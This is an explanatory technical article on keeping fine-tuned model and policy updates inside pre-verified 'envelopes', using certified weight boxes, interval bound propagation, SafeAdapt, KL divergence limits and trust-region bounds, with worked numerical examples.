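# Keeping learned policy updates inside a pre-verified envelope of allowed change

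## What an envelope of allowed changes is

Developers often keep training an AI model after it has passed its safety checks, either to teach it a new task or to correct a mistake that users have reported. Each time, they must either repeat the checks on the new version or rely on a model that nobody has examined. A full re-check can cost too much or take too long, and sometimes the original data is no longer available, as Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025).

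An envelope of allowed changes is a limit on how far training can move a model from a version that developers have checked for some property. The developers work out how far the model could change without losing the property, and confine all later training to that range. If they have drawn the range correctly, every version inside it keeps the property, and nobody needs to check for it again.

Published rules and advice differ on how much re-checking an update needs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends re-evaluating safety after any further training, even when the change seems minor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, counts further training among the changes that can make a safety claim lapse, but it may require only targeted tests after a minor change. The EU AI Act makes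 approval in advance possible. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" under the Act only if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan for it.

### Policies, weights and updates

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action or word, given what it has seen. A delivery robot's policy takes camera images and a position and assigns a probability to each possible move. A language model has the same form. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token.

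In both cases the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it uses to multiply the signals passing through it. A small controller may have a few thousand weights and a language model many billions. Training adjusts the weights, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, typically on a modest set of examples of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The model that passed the check is the base model, and any later change to its weights is an update.

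An update can disturb behaviour that nobody meant to change, because the same weights control a robot both in a corridor and at the top of the stairs. In language models, fine-tuning can weaken refusals of harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026) demonstrates this effect, which varied substantially in size between models and subject areas.

### The four parts of a scheme

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building and must not enter the stairwell, and its owners want to train it on a new route. Any envelope scheme for this robot needs a specification, evidence that the base model meets it, a region of allowed change, and a way to keep updates inside that region.

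The specification is the precise property that the check established. "Moves about safely" is too vague to check. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026), whose experiments use small grid worlds similar to this robot's setting, starts from a list of forbidden state-action pairs. An action is forbidden in a state if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step. A policy meets the specification if, in every state with a forbidden action, its most probable action is permitted. The list applies to only one building, so a robot that moves to another needs a new list. The definition also assumes that the robot always takes its most probable action. A policy that draws its actions at random, as language models usually do, could still occasionally pick a forbidden one.

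The base model has to meet the specification because an envelope can only preserve properties the model already has. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that making no change counts as a possible update, so if the base model fails the specification, the guarantee has failed before training starts.

A region that contains only the base model's own weights is always valid but useless, because it forbids every update. The task is to find a region large enough to learn in. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a region they call a locally invariant domain, or certified region, which is a connected set of weight values around the base model that all provably meet the specification. Enlarging such a region can never worsen the best result available on the new task, but it may not help if the region grows only in directions that don't matter for the new task.

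The usual way to enforce the envelope is projection, which moves a proposed set of weights to the nearest point inside the allowed region. When the region is a box, with an interval for each weight, projection is the same as clipping. If training pushes a weight to 0.46 and its ceiling is 0.43, the weight is set back to 0.43.

### Three places to draw the limit

The limit can apply to the robot's weights, to the probabilities its policy gives to actions, or to the actions its motors carry out.

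Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.40, and an analysis of the network proves that the robot still turns away from the stairwell door as long as this weight stays between 0.37 and 0.43 and every other weight stays within its own interval. Together, these intervals define a box of allowed policies. Every policy in the box turns away from the door, so the robot doesn't need to be monitored at run time. But single weights have no plain meaning, so an engineer cannot tell from the intervals which behaviours the box allows. The box will also exclude many harmless policies.

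A limit on probabilities restricts how far the updated policy's action probabilities can move from the base policy's, regardless of how much the weights change. One form caps the policy ratio, which is an action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the base policy. If the base robot enters the stairwell with probability 0.001 each time it passes the door, and the cap is 2, the updated robot enters with probability at most 0.002. The cap applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates. Over a hundred passes, the chance of at least one entry is up to about 18%, compared with about 10% for the base policy. Anisimov and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method of this kind, whose bound on the probability of a violation grows with the length of the task until it guarantees nothing.

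A limit on actions leaves the policy free to change in any way and intervenes before the motors receive a command. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, projecting it to the closest safe action, and masking, which lets the policy choose only from safe actions. The simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller, also works at this level. Provable safety of this kind requires a model of the robot and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety, so the survey rules the approach out where no such model exists. A filter can also hide that the policy no longer avoids the stairwell, and the owners may find out only when the filter's map goes out of date.

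### Hard limits, penalties and later checks

Many training methods discourage change without limiting it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard technique against forgetting, subtracts a penalty from the training objective that grows with the square of the distance each weight has moved. Suppose moving a weight by *d* earns a reward of *gd* and incurs a penalty of 10*d*². The best move is then *d* = *g*/20, which is 0.05 when *g* is 1 and 0.5 when *g* is 10. A large enough reward can therefore move the weight any distance. Projection onto an interval that allows a move of at most 0.03 would limit the move to 0.03 in both cases.

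Anisimov and colleagues compared the two approaches in Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. They took a policy that was safe on one 4×4 layout, trained it further on a layout with holes in different places, and then tested it on the first layout again, with ten repetitions. After unconstrained training, the policy still chose a safe move in 88% of the states where an unsafe one was possible, but only 10% of its episodes were free of unsafe moves. With EWC, the figures were 94% and 60%. With projection onto a certified box, both were 100%. All three methods mastered the new layout. The test environment is very small, but the comparison isolates the effect of the hard limit.

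The box also provides its guarantee before the update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a safe update mechanism as one whose result meets the specification for every possible training dataset, including one chosen by an adversary. A check made after an update covers only that update, so developers must repeat it for the next one. However, such a check can accept any safe policy, whatever its weights, whereas the box excludes all policies outside it, including safe ones. The box may even contain no policy that can do the new task. The theorem in *SafeAdapt* covers safety on the old task, not whether the box contains such a policy.

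### Measuring departure with KL divergence

A limit on probabilities needs some measure of how far one policy has moved from another. The most common is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

For each outcome, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability in P. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

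Suppose that at the stairwell door the base policy turns away with probability 0.99 and enters with probability 0.01, while the updated policy turns away with probability 0.90 and enters with probability 0.10. With the updated policy first, the divergence is

0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144.

With the base policy first, it is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071.

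KL divergence is therefore not symmetric, and the gap between the two directions can be much wider than this. If the base policy never enters the stairwell and the updated one does so 1% of the time, the divergence is infinite with the updated policy first and about 0.01 with the base policy first. An entirely new behaviour would barely count towards a limit on the second figure, so it matters which order a method uses.

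### Why a small change may not be small

In practice, a training method averages the divergence over all the states the robot visits, so a limit on that average may still allow large changes in rarely visited states. Every kind of envelope has a similar difficulty, because limiting the change in weights, average behaviour or rare behaviour does not, without further argument, limit the other two.

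Suppose the robot passes the stairwell door once in 10,000 decisions, and an update raises its probability of entering from 0.001 to 0.999 but changes nothing elsewhere. The divergence is about 6.9 at the door but only about 0.0007 when averaged over all 10,000 decisions. That average looks like no change, even though the robot now goes down the stairs almost every time it passes the door.

The distance the weights move is no better a guide to how much behavior changes. If the network scores "turn away" at 2.00 and "enter" at 1.99, a small change to one weight can reverse the choice. Large changes can also have no effect. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying every weight going into such a unit by ten and dividing every weight coming out of it by ten leaves the network's outputs exactly the same.

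The results in *SafeAdapt* illustrate the gap between average and rare behaviour. In Frozen Lake, wrong choices in 12% of the critical states made 90% of the episodes unsafe, presumably because those states lay on the agent's path. In a second game, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, the agent still chose wrongly in 7% of the critical states after unconstrained training, yet every episode was safe. It seems never to have reached those states, so a tester who only watched it play would have judged it safe.

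### Proofs, tests and language models

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, distinguish verification, which involves reasoning about potentially infinite spaces of behaviour, from testing, which gives evidence about a finite set of runs. A certificate proves that every member of a set meets the specification, whereas a test covers only the members tried and leaves untested paths unconstrained. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this limitation of software testing to language models.

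Statistics can extend a test's results somewhat beyond the answers sampled. Nazeri and colleagues apply a standard confidence interval to a language model's answers to one fixed prompt. If a tester samples 1,000 answers and finds none harmful, the interval at 99% confidence still allows a harmful answer about once in 190. That figure holds only for one prompt at one setting. In their example, raising the temperature (the randomness of the sampling) from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the number of harmful answers from zero to four. They also derive a bound without statistical uncertainty by adding up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers that a search finds. But this is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, and a safety certificate would need an upper bound.

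Some certificates combine proof and statistics. *Provably Safe Model Updates* proves a bound for every weight setting in the box, but the bound is on an average over data, such as the error rate on an old task. Developers can measure that average only on a sample, so they need a safety margin. With 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, one of the paper's formulas gives a margin of about 4.8 percentage points. To promise an error rate of at most 10%, developers must prove that no model in the box exceeds 5.2% on the sample.

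No current language model has been formally proven to behave as its developers intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that formal techniques cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most capable systems, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records little use of formal verification in production systems so far.

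Some of the obstacles may be permanent. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects the relevant theoretical results. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known general method can take impossibly long on large networks. For architectures that can run arbitrary programs, no procedure can always determine whether a non-trivial alignment property holds. These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified properties may still be checkable. The stairwell rule in a small network is such a property, but "never helps anyone do serious harm" is too broad and loosely specified to qualify. When a developer claims a guarantee that a fine-tuned language model has kept a property that broad, the evidence is a set of test results.

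## Certified regions of model weights

Even a small box of weights contains infinitely many networks, too many to test one at a time, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify the box by calculating with whole intervals of weights at once. Their method certifies classifiers, and *SafeAdapt* extends it to reinforcement learning policies. In both papers, the experiments certify either a small network or the last part of a large one.

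### What makes an update safe

Let θ stand for the model's weights, and let φ score the model's answer to an example, with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. An update mechanism M is any procedure that takes the current weights and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. M is safe in the sense defined earlier, or δ-safe, if, for every possible D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

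where the average E runs over examples (x, y) from the old task. With δ = 0.1, the updated model gets at most 10% of the old task wrong, whatever it has learned since.

Trying every possible dataset is impossible, so the method searches for a locally invariant domain T, in which every θ′ satisfies E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ. An update that always ends inside T is δ-safe.

The guarantee holds for any data and any training algorithm because the proof depends only on the final weights. Projection can return any point in T, not just the nearest. Projecting after every training step, rather than only at the end, extends the guarantee to the intermediate versions, which matters if the system is in use while it learns.

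The guarantee assumes that nothing except the certified weights changes. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales signals using running averages collected during training, breaks this assumption. InterContiNet, the forerunner of this method, left out such layers because nobody can predict how the averages will move. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, who introduced InterContiNet in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022), suggest that freezing the averages after the first task might solve the problem. A change to how a system prepares its inputs would also void the certificate.

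When a model learns several tasks in a row, each finished task gets its own region, and later updates must stay in the intersection of these regions. This intersection can shrink but never grow as tasks accumulate, unless the developers use the old data to compute new regions.

### Bounding every network in a box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a box for T, so that projection is simple clipping. Ideally, T would be the largest locally invariant domain, but the set of safe weights has an irregular shape, and finding its largest connected piece is computationally intractable. The box leaves less room to learn, but it does not weaken the guarantee as long as it lies inside the safe set.

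Interval bound propagation can prove that a box of weights, meaning a range for each weight, is safe. It passes ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit has input (1, 1) and weights (2, −1), and a positive score means "turn away from the stairwell". The score is 2 − 1 = 1. If each weight can move up or down by as much as 0.2, the first lies in [1.8, 2.2] and the second in [−1.2, −0.8]. The score is then at least 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and at most 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4. Because it is always positive, the decision is certified for every pair of weights in the box. If each weight could move by up to 0.5, the score could reach zero and the proof would fail.

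In a network with several layers, each layer's output intervals become the next layer's input intervals. From the second layer on, both the signals and the weights are intervals, and the product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. If an activation function never decreases as its input increases, as with ReLU, applying it to both endpoints gives the new interval.

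The calculation ends with an interval of scores for each possible answer. If the correct answer's lowest score is higher than every other answer's highest score, every network in the box gets that example right. If 930 of 1,000 old-task examples pass this test, every network in the box has at least 93% accuracy on those 1,000 examples. The whole calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

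### Why the bounds are loose

Interval arithmetic always gives a range that contains every possible value, but that range is often far too wide. Suppose a hidden unit produces a signal h in [0.8, 1.2], and the next layers compute h − 0.9h. The result equals 0.1h, so it lies in [0.08, 0.12] and is always positive. Interval arithmetic instead computes a range of [0.72, 1.08] for 0.9h and subtracts it from the range for h as if the two were independent. This gives a lower bound of 0.8 − 1.08 = −0.28 and an upper bound of 1.2 − 0.72 = 0.48. Because the range includes negative scores, a certificate that requires a positive score fails even though every network in the box is safe.

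The problem gets worse with depth. For example, suppose a layer turns two signals p and q into (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, with ReLU units omitted for simplicity. Two such layers in a row return the original p and q, so ten of them change nothing. Yet interval arithmetic makes each interval √2 times as wide at every layer, so its ranges are 32 times too wide after ten layers.

An interval on a first-layer weight goes through all of this widening, while one on a last-layer weight goes through none. If the certificate allows a half-width of 0.2 on a last-layer weight, it allows only about 0.006 on a comparable weight ten layers earlier. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect this pattern in real networks: in a deep enough one, the early layers are effectively frozen and only the last layers can still learn. They say that their method can in principle handle arbitrarily large models. That is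 true of the calculation, but the resulting box may not leave room for a useful update.

Certifying each example separately can also understate a model's worst-case accuracy. Suppose a model has one adjustable number b, which may lie anywhere in [−0.1, 0.3], and is tested on two examples. It gets one right when b is above 0 and the other right when b is below 0.2. Each example fails for some value of b, so the certified accuracy is 0%. But no value of b makes both fail, so the true worst-case accuracy is 50%.

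A method that carried h through the calculation as a symbol would arrive at 0.1h and give the exact range. Anisimov and colleagues suggest that CROWN, a family of verification methods, could replace intervals and give tighter bounds, though it needs more computation. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also allow for zonotopes, shapes that, unlike boxes, can represent relationships between quantities, but they present their algorithm for boxes.

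### Searching for a wide box

The search has to make the box as large as possible while keeping the certified error at or below δ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine the two aims in one expression:

size of box + λ · (δ − certified error).

λ sets the penalty for breaking the limit. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the box to increase the expression and adjusting λ to decrease it, which makes it a "primal-dual" search. When the certified error exceeds δ, λ rises and the next steps shrink the box. When the error is below δ, λ falls and the box grows.

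Gradient methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, but the number of correct answers changes in jumps. The search therefore uses the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. The algorithm then certifies the finished box on actual accuracy, so a poor search can make the box smaller than it could be but can't produce a false certificate.

In a test run, the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but smaller boxes from early in the search allowed the best performance on the next task. The search seems to enlarge the box by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while tightly constraining the weights that matter. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore stop the search early, save several boxes along the way and use whichever best suits the next round of training.

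InterContiNet works in the opposite direction, starting with a large box that may be unsafe and shrinking it until enough of the training examples pass. Each new task gets a smaller box inside the last one. A setting fixes what share of the original accuracy to guarantee. In one experiment the model reached 95.3% on its first task, and a setting of 95% guaranteed that it would never fall below about 90.5%. The guarantee was very cautious. Even when Wołczyk and colleagues guaranteed only 5% of the original accuracy, the model stayed above 90% on the first task throughout. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found the shrinking procedure numerically unstable, with learning rates that had to range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰.

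### From a sample to the whole task

The safety margin that extends a certificate from a sample to the whole task comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. For an error rate, with N examples and a probability β of being wrong, the margin is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.996/2,000) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points, compared with the 4.8 given earlier for 99% confidence. Four times as many examples would halve the margin.

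One small margin can cover infinitely many networks because the certificate scores each example once for the whole box, as 1 if some network in the box might get it wrong and 0 otherwise. Wołczyk and colleagues prove that the average of these scores is at least as high as the error rate of any network in the box, so Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for only one average. Normally, a tester who picks a model after seeing the test results can no longer trust them. Here, even an attacker who has seen all 1,000 examples cannot find a network in the box that breaks the bound, apart from the 5% chance that the sample was unrepresentative to begin with.

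The argument requires that the box be fixed before the examples are drawn. Suppose a text classifier has a weight for a word that appears in none of the 1,000 examples. A search that uses those examples can widen the interval for that weight without limit, because doing so never changes the certified error. The box then contains networks that fail on every text with that word, but the certified error does not reflect these failures. In 1,000 fresh examples, such texts would appear about as often as they do in reality.

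Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for examples held out from training, but their published algorithm trains the model on a dataset, passes the same dataset to the region search, and includes no separate set for the final certificate. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are computed on the training set and may not reflect a difference between training and test data. Developers can easily fix this by setting aside some old-task examples, using none of them for training or the search, and certifying the finished box on them.

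If training may choose among several saved boxes, all of their certificates must hold at once. The Split-MNIST settings imply up to ten saved boxes per search. Dividing the 5% risk among ten boxes raises the margin from 0.039 to about 0.051.

### What the experiments certified

Split-MNIST divides pictures of the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which a network learns one after another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and averaged the results over 100 runs. When the network was given the digit's pair at test time, it kept its earlier skills under every method. In the harder versions, it wasn't given the pair and had to identify either whether the digit was odd or even, or which of all the digits seen so far it was. Every method became less accurate in these versions as the network learned more pairs. The box method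 was roughly as accurate as EWC and other methods that offer no guarantee.

The developers can also keep some old examples and compute a new box around the latest weights whenever learning stalls. With 15,000 stored examples, this approach was better at recognizing digits than A-GEM, an established method that also stores old data. However, it is in part less appealing than the original method because it needs the old data and a new certificate after the update has begun.

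Knowing something about the next task helped much more than any general rule for choosing a box. In a two-task version of the digit-naming test, a box computed without knowledge of the second task allowed an accuracy of only 0.20 on it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used a small sample of second-task data to identify the weights that task needed. They gave those weights all of the room in the box and froze the other 82.5%, which raised accuracy to 0.73. Freezing 95% left too few adjustable weights to learn the task, and accuracy dropped to 0.07 or below. When they ranked the weights by importance to the old task instead, the best result was 0.39. These figures are averages over 15 runs, which varied widely (the standard deviation was 0.15 to 0.18 for the 0.73 result). A wrong guess about the next task would lower accuracy on that task but would not affect the guarantee on the old one.

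The experiment on Split-CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, started from ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers. The whole network was trained on the first pair of classes. After that, only the final layer was updated, and the certificate doesn't cover updates to the other layers. The results resembled those on Split-MNIST, and when the task was to classify whether a picture shows an animal, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the rival methods actually achieved.

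The tests with language models also certified only a simple classifier that reads a model's output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took models from OpenAI, Alibaba and others that turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content. They froze these models and trained one linear layer on top to recognise hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset of online comments. They then certified a box for that layer and updated it on five other hate-speech datasets. A similar test began with English reviews and moved on to sentiment in other languages. The boxes guaranteed a substantial part of the original accuracy, sometimes with slightly worse performance on the new task. Because the language models stayed frozen, these certificates don't limit what a language model might write after fine-tuning.

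Interval arithmetic also works best under these conditions. In a single linear layer with fixed inputs, each weight appears only once, so expressions like h − 0.9h can't arise and the bound for each example is exact. Good results there don't show how well the method would work on the dozens of layers below.

The box method added a modest amount of computing time at this scale. Learning two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. The search for the box accounted for 13 of the 27 additional seconds. InterContiNet took 70 seconds.

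The earlier results for InterContiNet suggest that limiting weights itself reduces accuracy. Wołczyk and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 72.6% on Split-CIFAR10 when the network was given the class pair. Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs but provides no guarantees and leaves the weights free, reached 93.0%.

### SafeAdapt and the states a policy visits

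Unlike a classifier, a policy helps determine which inputs it receives next. Suppose developers certify a robot's policy on the states that the base policy visits, and the base policy always keeps to the left-hand corridor. An update inside the box might send the robot down the right-hand corridor, which the certificate does not cover. The developers can't sample states from the updated policy instead, because it doesn't exist when they compute the box.

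Anisimov and colleagues avoid this circularity by covering every state in which something could go wrong, whether or not any policy is likely to visit it. From the list of forbidden state-action pairs, they extract the critical states, where at least one action is forbidden, and the safe actions in each. For every setting of the weights in the box, the most probable action in each critical state must be safe. No route through the environment can then lead to a forbidden action. Because the list is complete, the guarantee needs no margin for sampling error. It also does not weaken as episodes get longer, unlike the bound in SPoRt, a method that limits policy ratios.

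The "most probable action" changes abruptly, so the search again needs a smooth substitute. Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, a total above M/(1 + M) is enough, for the following reason:

- The M safe actions together have a probability above M/(1 + M), so on average each has more than 1/(1 + M), and the most probable safe action must have more than that too.
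- The unsafe actions share the remainder, which is less than 1/(1 + M), so no single unsafe action can reach 1/(1 + M).

The most probable action is therefore a safe one. With one safe action the threshold is 1/2, and with three it is 3/4. If the number of safe actions varies between states, the method uses the largest M, because a total above the highest threshold is also above the lower ones. Interval bound propagation gives the lowest total any policy in the box could have in each critical state, and the search widens the box only while all these totals stay above the threshold.

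A policy can be safe without clearing the threshold. For example, if a state has five actions, and the only safe one has probability 0.25 while each of the others has 0.1875, the policy chooses the safe action even though 0.25 is well below 1/2. The paper's list of properties includes the claim that any policy below the threshold is unsafe. This example, from the paper's own appendix, disproves that claim, but the main theorem doesn't rely on it. A higher total probability for the safe actions doesn't always mean a safer policy either. With two safe actions and an unsafe one, the probabilities 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 lead to a safe choice, while 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 lead to an unsafe one, even though the safe total has risen from 0.60 to 0.61. The total is therefore a reliable guide for the search only above the threshold.

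To get more policies over the threshold, the method divides the network's scores by a small temperature before calculating the probabilities. This sharpens the probabilities without changing the order of the actions. At a temperature of 0.1, the safe action's probability in the five-action example rises from 0.25 to about 0.82, which passes easily.

Anisimov and colleagues also fine-tuned the base policy on the list of safe actions before computing the box, because training for reward teaches a policy little about states far from its usual path, and the certificate requires a safe choice in all of those states. In the earlier Frozen Lake comparison, only projection had kept every episode safe. They then repeated that comparison on grids of three sizes with a different arrangement of holes, using the same small network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

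| Grid | Method | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe episodes on old layout | Success on new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Free updates | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| 4×4 | EWC | 67% | 30% | 100% |
| 4×4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6×6 | Free updates | 52% | 0% | 100% |
| 6×6 | EWC | 74% | 10% | 100% |
| 6×6 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8 | Free updates | 49% | 0% | 100% |
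| 8×8 | EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8×8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

On the largest grid, the policy inside the box no longer always learned the new layout. That 8×8 grid has only 64 squares, so the box limits learning even on a small problem, although a larger network might not reach this limit until the grid is larger. Frozen Lake is also the easier of the two games in one respect, because the policy's input includes a marker for the current layout, which the policy can use to keep the old and new behaviour separate.

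### What SafeAdapt assumes

The theorem requires a finite set of states and actions, a complete and correct list of forbidden state-action pairs, and a base policy that already clears the threshold. Anisimov and colleagues argue that engineers can often supply the list as a rule, such as "if adjacent to a hole, moving toward it is unsafe", without a full model of the environment. A program can then apply the rule to every state.

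The theorem also assumes at least one safe action in every critical state, which is harder to guarantee outside a grid world. The list forbids actions based only on what happens one step later. A robot rolling quickly towards the stairwell may not have taken a forbidden action yet, but by the time it reaches the edge, no action can stop it. To satisfy the assumption, the list must also forbid actions that lead to states with no safe action, and finding those actions requires knowledge of how the robot moves. Future work could derive the list from a shield, a runtime filter that engineers build from a model of the environment.

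The assumption that the agent always takes its most probable action also matters. In the five-action example, a policy that samples actions from its probabilities would choose an unsafe one 75% of the time and still pass after sharpening.

The guarantee covers only safety on the old task. While learning a new layout, the agent can still fall into the new holes, which are not on the list. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the agent performs the old task. After the update, SafeAdapt's agent still reached the goal of the original Frozen Lake layout in nine runs out of ten, but in Poisoned Apple its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unconstrained updates. It still avoided the poisoned apples but had lost much of its ability to collect good ones, because the specification didn't require it to keep that ability.

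A follow-up by Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli aims to preserve more than safety. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, presented at the 2026 workshop *Continual Adaptation at Scale* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, introduces CertAlign, which confines updates to weights that provably retain the source task's behaviour. "Alignment" here means agreement with the old policy, not with human values. In Frozen Lake and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, CertAlign was the only method tested that preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice, and the agent could still learn to some extent. Unlike in a grid world, position and speed in Lunar Lander vary continuously, so no list can contain every state. A certificate based on a finite set of recorded states would not cover the states in between.

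### Obstacles to scaling up

A certificate also depends on the arithmetic of the machine that runs the network, because proofs usually assume exact numbers and computers round them. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies individual changes to a network over continuous ranges of inputs, limits its claims to exact arithmetic for this reason. Rounding can also move a weight out of its box. Many large models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has no value between about 0.3691 and 0.3711. If training clips a weight to a floor of 0.37, it is stored as 0.3691, which is outside the certified interval. Developers can avoid this by rounding towards the inside of the box, provided the box contains a storable value other than the base weight. In the early layers of a deep network, the intervals may be too narrow for that.

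A certificate cannot make up for a mistake in the specification. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which deals with small networks that language models write to order, gives the example of a network built to an outdated tax schedule, which can be proved correct just as easily as one built to the current schedule. It also warns that a certified network fails silently on inputs outside its stated domain, and recommends shipping a guard that detects them.

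A SafeAdapt-style list of states is infeasible for language models, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Averaging over a sample, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do, avoids the list but is better at limiting common errors than rare ones. A guarantee of 90% accuracy allows the updated model to fail on the most important 10% of cases, and an attacker who controls the training data could aim for those. Developers would need about 150 million examples to bring the Hoeffding margin down to one in 10,000 at 95% confidence. A bound designed for rare events needs only about 30,000, but every network in the box would have to pass on every example, and the intervals used to check this widen at each layer.

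Estimating the damage from a weight change is easier to scale than proving a limit on it. *The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, presented at the same workshop as CertAlign, estimates the loss of aligned behaviour caused by a weight change u as ½uᵀFu. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect the model's output probabilities. Setting a limit on this estimate gives an ellipsoid of allowed changes, which can be long in directions that hardly affect the outputs and narrow in the others. In experiments with LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, the estimates matched the measured losses closely across 30 tasks (R² = 0.991). However, the formula ignores all terms beyond the second order, and those terms grow as the weights move further from the base model. Without a proven limit on them, the ellipsoid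 may contain updates that do much more damage than estimated, and an attacker's choice of training data could lead to one.

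## Trust regions: limiting each training step

A trust region limits how far a single training step may move a policy. It applies to the policy's action probabilities, so it needs no interval arithmetic and works on networks of any size. PPO, the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models, uses an approximate trust region. However, researchers invented trust regions to keep learning stable, not to preserve a previously verified property.

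### Where trust regions came from

In reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own training data, so a bad update leads to worse data, and performance can collapse. The algorithm also has to estimate each new policy's performance from data that the old policy collected, and this data becomes less informative as the two policies differ more.

Sham Kakade and John Langford addressed this problem in 2002 with conservative policy iteration. The method finds a promising new policy but adopts only a mixture of the old and new policies. For example, the agent might follow the old policy with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.1. They proved a lower bound on how well the mixture performs. Mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks, so *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any new policy that stays close to the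 old one.

### Why a nearby policy is predictable

Schulman and colleagues measure performance by the discounted return, the sum of all rewards with the reward at step *t* multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. The advantage of an action is how much more return it brings than the old policy's average in that state.

The exact change in return is the sum of the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states it visits. The algorithm has no data on those states yet, so it uses the states the old policy visited. This estimate, called the surrogate, differs from the exact change only because the two policies visit different states.

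The size of the error depends on α, the largest total variation between the two policies in any state. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. If ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, the argument runs as follows:

- In each state, one can couple the two policies so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The chance that they have parted after *t* steps is then at most *t*α.
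- The old policy's advantages average zero in every state, so moving α of the probability changes the average by at most 2αε. If the policies have parted and are in different states, the surrogate is off by at most twice that, or 4αε.
- The expected error at step *t* is therefore at most *t*α · 4αε. Multiplying by γᵗ and summing over all steps gives 4εγα²/(1 − γ)².

The error grows with the square of α, while the possible gain grows in proportion to α, so a small enough step is certain to help if the surrogate predicts a large enough gain for its size. The gain is at most 2αε/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 exceeds the error bound only when α is below about 0.005, so no state's action probabilities may shift by more than about half a percentage point.

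Steps used in practice are much larger. A common limit is a KL divergence of 0.01, and α² is at most the largest KL divergence in any state. With α² = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the error bound is 4 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 396, although the return cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Replacing *t*α with the exact probability that the two policies have chosen different actions, 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, lowers the bound to about 36. The surrogate gain at that step size is still at most 20, so the theorem, though sound, cannot guarantee improvement for any step that uses the full limit.

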